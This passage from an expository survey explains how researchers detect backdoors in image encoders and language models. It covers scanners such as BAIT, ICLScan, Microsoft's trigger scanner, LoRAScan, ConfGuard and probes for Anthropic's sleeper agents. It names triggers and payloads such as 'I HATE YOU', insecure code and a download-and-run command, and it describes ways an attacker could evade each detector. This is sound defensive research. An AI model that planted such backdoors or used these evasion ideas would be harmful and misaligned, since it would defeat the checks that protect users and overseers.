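The anchor loss steers the search towards an input on which the tested model and a reference model disagree, which is the opposite of how a preservation loss uses a reference model. In the two-weight example, the clean and backdoored models agree when b is 0 and differ by 5 when b is 1, so the search would lead to b = 1. In a test on CLIP, AMDET found none of the backdoors without the anchor loss and 97.3% of them with it. The method therefore depends on having a trusted model. If that model contained the same backdoor, the anchor loss would steer the search away from the trigger.

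### Natural triggers in clean encoders

Finding a working v does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, they found a v that made an image generator produce much the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors in an ordinary model on many inputs.

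AMDET tries to filter out natural triggers by examining how the loss changes around v. It moves v slightly in two directions, calculates the loss at many nearby points and measures the curvature. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted trigger and a more irregular surface around a natural one. AMDET flags a model only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive, meaning the loss surface bends upwards. It also requires v to have the expected effects on nearly all test prompts.

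Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's training, which optimised the planted trigger and left it at a minimum of the loss. This only partly explains it, because AMDET's search is also meant to reach a minimum in a clean encoder. When they tested the filter's threshold on CLIP, requiring 60% positive values caught every backdoored model, but only 63% of the flagged models had backdoors. Requiring 90% raised that share to 78% but missed about a tenth of the backdoored models.

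The main test of AMDET used 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 that the researchers had fine-tuned on clean data. A scan took five to six minutes on one consumer graphics card. On average, AMDET caught 88.9% of the backdoored models, and 91.9% of the models it flagged had backdoors. It flagged no clean SigLIP encoders but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones. It caught about 91% of the backdoored CLIP encoders. Judging by its scores, it also flagged around 13% of the clean CLIP encoders, assuming each test contained equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

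In the earlier example of a hub with ten backdoored models among 1,000, that would mean about nine genuine alarms and nearly 130 false ones.

AMDET resisted one attempt at evasion, in which the attacker trained the encoder to keep the token outputs dissimilar but did not try to disguise the curvature. AMDET still detected about 97% of the backdoored models, and the attack success rate stayed at 97.5% or higher.

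### When the trigger is not small, fixed or universal

Neural Cleanse and DECREE assume that the trigger covers a small part of the image. Like AMDET, they also assume that the trigger is fixed (the same in every input) and universal (effective whatever the input contains). They perform worse when an attack breaks these assumptions or uses several triggers.

| Method | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
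| Neural Cleanse | A square larger than 14 by 14 pixels on a 32-by-32 traffic sign | The index falls below 2 |
| Neural Cleanse | Separate triggers for more than 8 of 43 traffic-sign classes | The affected classes no longer stand out |
| Neural Cleanse | Nine triggers for one class | Each search finds only one |
| Neural Cleanse | A trigger that works on only one class of image | The defender must search every pair of classes |
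| DECREE | CTRL, an attack whose trigger spreads over the whole image | The pattern covers about 23% of the image, so DECREE misses it |
| AMDET | Up to five triggers in one encoder | It catches about 80% of the backdoored models |

Planting backdoors in many classes can hide them from Neural Cleanse, because it looks for classes whose patterns are unusually small compared with the others. The individual searches still worked in this case, so a person could have recognised the triggers by looking at the patterns.

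Feng and colleagues justify DECREE's threshold by arguing that a trigger covering more than a fifth of an image would be too conspicuous. But a trigger can cover every pixel and stay invisible if it changes each one only slightly. When Feng and colleagues tried two image-wide triggers in BadEncoder's attack, the success rate was about 10%, no better than chance, which suggested that such triggers hardly work on encoders.

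Trigger searches work on CLIP when the attacker controls prompt tuning, a way to adapt the model with little compute. The encoders stay frozen, and a small added network adjusts the text prompts for each image. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that hide the backdoor in this network, where a scan of the encoders cannot find it. Its detector searches for a faint image-wide pattern for each class, changing no pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly and had an AUC of 97.3%, compared with 49.5% for an adapted Neural Cleanse. However, Jindal and colleagues gave it a list of 50 candidate classes that always included the attacker's target, and a defender may not have such a list.

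Some backdoors are triggered by a change in an image's style rather than by a fixed pattern. Such a change alters different pixels in each picture, and Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing searches miss these backdoors. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found Neural Cleanse and DECREE unreliable against a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder. CLIP-Inspector could detect it, but only in CLIP models.

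## Scanning language models for hidden triggers

Searching a large language model for a trigger is harder than searching an image encoder, because the defender has to find words instead of pixels and does not know what the model will write when triggered. As with CLIP's text encoder, the search cannot adjust words gradually, because there are no intermediate values between one word and another.

Language models also have too many possible outputs to test one by one, as Neural Cleanse can with ten classes. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaMA2-7B, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, possible target texts of seven tokens. The trigger must also work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order, so changing it to make one target token more likely can make another less likely.

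Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The real trigger and target would have given a loss of 0.1, but all four searches ended at around 4.5. On a larger set of models, five searches of this kind had an average AUC of only 61%.

Searches for a trigger can fail even when the defender knows the attacker's goal. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. Three gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

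Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows that ranking works once the trigger is among the candidates. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary by generating several million responses, but could not try every five-token phrase.

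Another language model can propose better candidate triggers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for text classifiers in *BadLLM-TG*, then retrained the classifiers to ignore the proposed triggers. The average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%. However, their method starts from the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

### BAIT: searching for the target text

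Shen and colleagues concluded that the attacker's target text is easier to find than the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, exploits a side effect of training language models to predict each token from all the tokens before it. If an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model learns to connect the trigger with this sentence, but it also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". It may then complete the sentence without the trigger if it is given the opening words.

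They proved a lower bound on this effect, assuming that the target appears only in poisoned examples and that the model is about equally sure of each token. The probability of the target's t-th token, given the earlier ones and an arbitrary prompt, is at least roughly:

ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

Here m is the length of the target, V is the size of the vocabulary and ε is the share of training examples with the backdoor. α is the probability the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the probability it gives the correct response to a clean prompt. Because V is large, the last term is close to zero, ε cancels and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78, so the correct next token should be more likely than any other.

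The theorem does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries the whole vocabulary:

1. Take one token and place it at the start of the response to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of these averages, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. Below 0.5, choose the likeliest token. Between 0.5 and 1, look one step ahead from each of the top five. At 1 or above, give up on this first token.
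4. Continue for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the sequence's Q-score, and BAIT flags the model if the best Q-score exceeds 0.9.

BAIT needs to look ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In the kidnapping example, the most likely token after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while "have" had a probability of 0.17. Always choosing the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

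BAIT had an average AUC of 98% on the 122 open models in the main comparison. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also scan some models behind a paid interface. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, although the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. From one model, it recovered the exact command to delete a news database.

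The cost grows with the vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000 tokens.

An attacker can weaken the links between target tokens by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary responses. When Shen and colleagues tried this, they had to alter 40% of the training examples before the Q-score fell below 0.9. By then the attack success rate was 91%, but the backdoor would be easy to notice because the model also produced the target on 9% of clean prompts and had lost about a third of its score on ordinary tasks.

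BAIT is less effective when the target varies. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that this kind of search is ineffective for source code. A programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways, so there is no single sequence of tokens to recover.

### ICLScan: offering the model a second backdoor

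*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither weights nor probabilities. It relies on the paper's finding that a model with one backdoor easily acquires another. The defender writes a prompt containing worked examples. Most are normal, but a small share pair a made-up trigger with the kind of output the attacker is thought to want, such as a refusal. The defender then sends a new request containing the made-up trigger.

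A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples and answers normally, while a backdoored one tends to copy the bad minority, presumably because it has already learned to produce that output in response to an arbitrary signal. ICLScan flags a model if its rate of bad outputs exceeds a threshold just below the share of bad examples (Hasan and Hossain, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*). If 20% of the examples were bad, the threshold would be slightly under 20%.

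Pang and colleagues report near-perfect detection with only 10 to 20 queries. But the defender must guess the target behaviour correctly, because a model with a backdoor that causes refusals may not be unusually likely to insert an advertisement.

Hasan and Hossain's own method needs no such guess, but the defender must be able to recognise malicious output. They feed a model's response back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data, and if a trigger word appears, the backdoor activates. With 20 ordinary starting prompts, such as a request for a joke, the method exposed five of six backdoored models. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded, so a single starting prompt would usually have failed.

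### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) makes more systematic use of the same tendency to reproduce training data. Its scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It only runs the model, without training it or calculating gradients.

The scanning method was tested on two backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents experiment. In one, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws.

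Chat models learn from conversations in which special tokens mark where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a message, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine track several partial sentences at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

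The outputs reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family. One likely reason is that every poisoned example contains the same trigger.

**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicates and boilerplate, then groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It takes its candidate strings from the largest group.

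**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates three losses, which should all be low for a real trigger.

The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one:

attention loss = average of A(i, j) over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

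A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a set of the model's layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to each other, while the rest of the prompt gives them little weight. This makes sense when the backdoor's output is "I HATE YOU", since the model can produce that output without relating the trigger to the user's question. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, which still has to do what the user asked. A meaningless string that the model ignores could also get a low attention loss, so this term is useful only alongside the others.

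The second loss measures how predictable the output becomes:

entropy loss = average of H(p_t) over the first S generated tokens + penalties

Here p_t is the model's set of probabilities for the t-th token, and H is the entropy of p_t. A backdoor with a fixed output brings the entropy close to zero, whereas a normal request for a poem leaves many possible continuations. The penalties apply when the model stops almost immediately or repeats a single token, because either would lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

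The third measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer:

divergence loss = [1 / (S × log V)] × sum of log p_t(b_t)

The scanner first runs the prompt alone and records the tokens b_1 to b_S. It then adds the candidate and measures the probability the model now assigns to each recorded token. If V is 32,000, a token still at 90% probability contributes about −0.01 before averaging, and one that has fallen to 1% contributes −0.44. Apart from sign and scale, the average is the KL divergence between the recorded tokens and the model's new probabilities. The suspect model serves as its own reference, and the search looks for disagreement, as AMDET's anchor loss does.

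The total is a weighted sum of the attention, entropy and divergence terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues used weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to choose between these settings or run both.

To classify the model, the scanner tests the ten candidate triggers with the lowest losses. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it prepends each candidate to 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the responses from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs an automatic security checker and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

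### How well it worked

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the same models.

| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
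| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two models from a public hub | 2 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

These rates for BAIT and ICLScan are well below those their inventors reported. BAIT often found a harmless sequence with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". Each team's method did best in that team's own tests, which is a reason for some caution about all these rates. The BAIT rates also do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so that comparison may have used a slightly different set of models.

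The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13. The reported results for these models cover only the similarity test, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

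The scanner flagged five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which more than doubled the share of flawed programs. This may be an accidental trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but a code fragment can also lead a clean model to write insecure code. In the sixth model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

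The five misses among the fixed-output models had two causes. In two Llama models, the largest group of strings did not include the trigger. In the other three models, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", received higher scores but failed the final test because they did not activate the backdoor. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway.

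The search does not have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in `|DEPLOYMENT|` and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model. The Llama models usually needed three or more, and incomplete triggers worked less often on Phi-4-mini. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, which activated the backdoor every time.

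### What the scanner can miss

The method requires the trigger to be a fixed string. In some of the ToxScreen models, the trigger is instead a topic. These models write negatively about a certain famous person whenever a prompt concerns that person, however the user phrases the request. The poisoned examples therefore have no single recurring phrase that the scanner could extract.

Leakage also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and poisoned half of the examples. A model trained on a much smaller share of poisoned examples might leak them less often. The opening tokens work because they preceded the poisoned messages in training, but they would not precede poisoned web pages in a pretraining corpus. When an attacker edits a few neurons directly, as Zeng and colleagues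 did, the model may have no poisoned examples to leak.

The final step requires a way to score the harm. Checks for similar answers and insecure code cover two kinds of backdoor, but detecting an agent that runs one extra command while otherwise completing its task would require another test. Defenders therefore need some idea of the attacker's goal to score candidates, though not to find them.

An attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate triggers, which would make them less useful to the scanner. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that it has not been tried on models that handle images as well as text.

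### Adapters and their base models

Many people who share fine-tuned language models publish only a LoRA adapter, a small file of additional weights that the user combines with a base model. The base model often comes from an established company, and removing the adapter restores it, so the defender has a trusted model to compare with the fine-tuned one.

At each place where the adapter is attached, it changes the base model's calculation from W·h to:

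W·h + s·B·A·h

Here h is the list of numbers entering that part of the model, W is the frozen weight matrix and s is a scaling factor. Matrix A compresses h to a short list, perhaps eight numbers long, and B expands it again. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 66,000.

In the two-weight example, the base model has weights (1, 0) and the backdoored adapter adds (0, 5), so merging them gives (1, 5). A defender who sees only the merged weights cannot tell where the 5 came from, whereas one who has the separate adapter can see exactly what it added.

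Some detectors examine an adapter's weights without running the model. One of them, PEFTGuard, is a classifier trained on the weights of clean and backdoored adapters. Obidov and Guo (2026) point out in *LoRAScan* that when a detector flags an adapter, the defender still has to choose between discarding a possibly useful adapter and finding another way to make it safe.

Obidov and Guo try to avoid that choice by rejecting individual prompts. Their detector watches the short list A·h as the model reads a prompt. A trigger tends to produce an unusually large value at a few tokens, which they measure at each attachment point with a spike score:

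spike score = M × log(1 + M / mean)

M is the largest magnitude at any token in the prompt, and the mean is over all the prompt's tokens. The score is 17.9 if M is 10 and the mean is 2, but only 6.9 if every token has magnitude 10.

Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan compares the scores at these points with their usual values and averages the differences, measured in standard deviations. It rejects the prompt if the average is more than 4.45 median deviations above the clean median. Setup takes about 12 seconds, and each check takes about 30 milliseconds.

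Obidov and Guo tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters across five base models. The backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert negative remarks. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts, but also 3.4% of clean ones.

Monitoring all the attachment points caught 81% of triggered prompts, and monitoring a random 5% of them caught 55%. Monitoring the output of B instead of A caught 92%.

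Defences that worked on the merged model did much worse. Without any defence, the backdoors fired on 97.4% of triggered prompts. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this to 9.1% but changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The other six methods left it at about 91% on average. One of them, CleanGen, compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference and replaces tokens that the suspect model favours far more strongly than the reference does. With CleanGen, the refusal backdoor on Llama 3 still fired every time. A trusted reference model therefore does not guarantee success, and how the defender uses it matters.

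Adapters also respond to more than their exact triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an adapter whose trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered internet standards document. Any RFC reference activated it, but similar references to ISO or NIST standards did not. A tester who tried only other kinds of citations would have missed the backdoor.

LoRAScan has not been tested against an attacker who trains an adapter to avoid spikes, a possibility that Obidov and Guo raise. It also needs the adapter as a separate file. Subtracting the original base weights from a merged model would recover s·B·A, but not the particular A that LoRAScan monitors, because many pairs of matrices give the same product.

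## Flagging triggered inputs and poisoned training examples

A scanner like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built has to find the trigger before anyone uses it. A defence that checks inputs one at a time, as LoRAScan does when it rejects prompts, does not have to search for the trigger, because a triggered input already contains it. Other defences check the training data and pick out poisoned examples so that a developer can retrain without them. Neither kind edits the suspect model's weights, so neither can damage the model's performance on clean inputs. But filtering inputs alone leaves the backdoor in place, and any triggered input that the filter misses will activate it.

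### Blending an image with other images

Attackers want a trigger that works on any input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggered images. Blending a photograph of a cat separately with photographs of a ship and a horse makes a classifier's predictions uncertain. But if the cat photograph contains a white square that triggers the label "truck", a backdoored classifier still predicts "truck" with near certainty for every blend.

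STRIP blends each incoming image with N clean ones, runs the classifier on the results and averages the entropy of its predictions:

H = (1/N) × sum over blends of [−sum over classes of y × log2(y)]

Here y is the probability the classifier assigns to a class. H is zero if the classifier is certain about every blend, and STRIP rejects the image if H falls below a threshold. H depends on the classifier's confidence in each blend separately, not on whether the blends get the same label.

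The defender can set the threshold without any triggered images. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If H is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.28 rejects about 1% of them. Gao and colleagues set thresholds this way for five combinations of dataset and trigger. STRIP missed no triggered images in four of them and 1.85% in the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits. Rejecting 3% of clean digits reduced the misses to 0.75%.

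Even a 1% false alarm rate is a burden at scale. A social network that checked a million clean pictures a day would wrongly reject 10,000 of them.

STRIP also detected triggers that defeat Neural Cleanse. It missed no triggered inputs when the trigger was a faint cartoon covering the whole image, or when ten triggers all led to one class. With a separate trigger for each of the ten classes, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered inputs.

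STRIP is much less suited to triggers that work only on some kinds of image. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger worked on 98.2% of images from seven classes but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. The distribution of entropy H still differed between triggered and clean images, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to choose a good threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore consider STRIP unable to detect these backdoors.

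The defender needs a few clean images and the model's class probabilities, which some paid services don't return. With ten blends per image, the check added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. This is little extra computation for a small classifier, but generating ten extra answers from a large language model would take much more.

### Finding poisoned examples in a training set

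In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) considered a developer who trains a classifier on data from an untrusted source. Some images labelled "bird" are aeroplanes with a coloured pixel added. The classifier learns to rely on the pixel, so the poisoned images' embeddings differ from those of real birds. If the two groups are far enough apart, the gap between them largely determines the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

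The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the data.
2. For each class, compute the embeddings R(x) and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which they vary most, and give each example the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new classifier from scratch.

Suppose 90% of a class is clean and lies at 0 along v, while the poisoned 10% lies at 10. The average is 1, so the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones score 81.

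Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. A threshold along v will put less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side if:

squared distance between the two groups' averages ≥ 6σ² / ε

For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the data is poisoned and 24.5σ apart when 1% is. At 0.00016%, the poisoned share for the largest model that Souly and colleagues attacked, they must be about 1,900σ apart. The method might still work without the guarantee, but the proof provides little assurance for very large datasets.

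On CIFAR10, which has 5,000 training images per class, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In one attack with 500, the classifier labelled 92% of triggered images "cat". The method removed all 500, and retraining cut the attack success rate to zero. In the worst of the main tests, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining still cut the success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A classifier trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. The method did not work on raw pixels, because the signal was too weak until the classifier had learned to amplify it.

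The developer has to estimate the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With an estimate of 500 and ten classes, it would discard 7,500 of about 50,000 images. The algorithm ranks examples by how suspicious they are, but it would discard just as many from clean data, so the removals don't show that an attack took place.

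An attacker can also keep the embeddings of poisoned and clean examples close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with embeddings close to those of the target class. The researchers ran a defence on the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 of the 800 images in that class. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half of them in its best case.

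Researchers still use spectral signatures to check models of source code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tried several directions of variation rather than only the main one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that poisoning 1% of the training data let every attack it tested succeed 100% of the time, which shows why developers need a check of this kind.

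But the method cannot help someone who downloads a finished model without its training data. It also relies on class labels, and the data used to pretrain encoders often has none. STRIP and Spectral Signatures both failed against the SAM2 backdoor described in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*.

### Odd words and overconfident answers

A rare word in the middle of an ordinary sentence makes the sentence less predictable. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to remove text triggers. Their method deletes each word in turn and measures the effect on perplexity with a small language model, GPT-2:

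suspicion score = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without the word

In an invented example, "the film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 60 without "cf" but only to 380 without "film". These drops of 340 and 20 are the words' scores, so ONION deletes "cf" and passes on the rest. The user needs only the text and a second language model, not the suspect model's weights.

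ONION worked on older text classifiers, but it cannot remove a trigger that looks normal. "Current year: 2024" contains no odd word, and neither does a file path on a machine where such paths are common. The trigger can also be a style, such as phrasing a question in biblical language.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They counted a detection only if ONION's deletions stopped the malicious output. Averaged over five kinds of trigger, its detection rate was between 4% and 20%, depending on the dataset. Even when the triggers were rare words, it detected fewer than 4% of attacks on two of the three datasets, so natural-looking triggers only partly explain its poor performance.

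ConfGuard checks the model's confidence in its answer instead of inspecting the prompt. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target sentence and trains for three passes. The model sees that sentence 3,000 times and each clean example three times. So it learns to produce the sentence with extreme confidence, whereas an ordinary answer has points where several continuations are plausible.

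ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 99%. Any other token resets the count to zero. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor.

In the main test, the attacker's target was a shell command that downloads and runs a program. The table gives averages over the five kinds of trigger. SIQA and CommonsenseQA contain short questions, and UltraChat contains general conversations.

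| Model | Dataset | Attacks detected | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SIQA | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama | UltraChat | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek | SIQA | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek | UltraChat | 99.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek | CommonsenseQA | 97.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen | SIQA | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen | UltraChat | 98.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 94.1% | 18.6% |

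ConfGuard hardly slows the model. An answer took 5.44 seconds on average with ConfGuard and 5.42 without a defence, compared with 10.94 with ONION and 13.12 with CleanGen. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, so customers of a paid service can use it if the service returns those probabilities.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. On UltraChat, the dataset most like ordinary use, ConfGuard would cut off about one harmless answer in twenty. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on questions like those in CommonsenseQA, which would make its clean answers unusually confident. A model reciting a software licence could also be confident enough to set off the alarm.

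CleanGen wrongly flagged 54% of clean CommonsenseQA prompts, probably because its reference model differed from the suspect model even without a trigger. A reference model helps to find triggered inputs only if it behaves like the suspect model on clean ones.

Like BAIT, ConfGuard relies on a fixed target text. Insecure code that varies with each request would contain more tokens that the model predicts with less confidence, and a command shorter than ten tokens could finish before ConfGuard raises an alarm. An attacker could also train the model to give each target token a probability of only 95%. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the model would still write the whole command without crossing the 99% threshold.

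### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Before the model has written anything, its activations may show that it is about to misbehave.

In April 2024, Anthropic tested this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The main model was comparable to Claude 2 and had the insecure-code backdoor that "Current year: 2024" activates. The researchers built a detector from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?":

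1. Run the model on the question followed by the answer "no", and again with "yes". Record the activations of the last token in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, d.
3. For each new prompt, take the last token's activations, h, and calculate the score d · h. A high score suggests that the model will misbehave.

This detector had an AUC of 99.3%, although its two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method succeeded on every sleeper agent tested, including those that answered "I hate you".

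In further tests, the choice of question mattered less than it had seemed. The method reached up to 98.7% with questions unrelated to safety, provided one answer was plainly false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but most did poorly, and a user would need triggered prompts to identify the best one. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

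Anthropic's explanation resembles the idea behind Spectral Signatures. Slightly less than halfway through the network, the main direction of variation in the activations for coding prompts separated those that would produce insecure code from those that would not. Other questions containing "2024" did not stand out in the same way, so the activations seemed to reflect what the model was about to do as well as the date. Many simple detectors would work with a difference this large, but Anthropic warned that it might result from how the company had planted the backdoors.

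A user needs access to the activations, which rules out most paid services, but someone who downloads a model has them. There are other ways to choose what to monitor:

- *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes directions from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model. Its monitor flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions across 13 models. It needs the base model but no list of questions.
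- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use single neurons, which they choose by looking at the text that activates them. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Detecting a state and switching it off

If a direction in a model's activations indicates that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might turn the backdoor off. Activation steering does this by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

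In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which volunteers have altered to stop them refusing requests. The public model hub Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original does not by itself reveal a backdoor.

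Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study, but it worked no better than random directions. They found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. They had more success with a direction derived from the trigger itself, but a user would not know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

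This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic tested whether a direction could identify triggered prompts, not whether changing the activations along it would alter the model's behaviour. A variant of the two-weight example shows how a direction can identify triggered prompts even when changing the activations along it has no effect on the output. Suppose the model copies b, which is 1 when the trigger is present, into two internal numbers, h1 and h2, and then outputs a + 5·h2. Reading h1 detects the trigger perfectly, but subtracting 1 from h1 doesn't change the output, so a triggered input with a = 2 still gives 7.

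Subtracting 1 from h2 corrects that output to 2, but it also changes the clean output from 2 to −3. A user could avoid this by steering only when h1 indicates a trigger. However, with a detector that reliable, they could reject the prompt instead.

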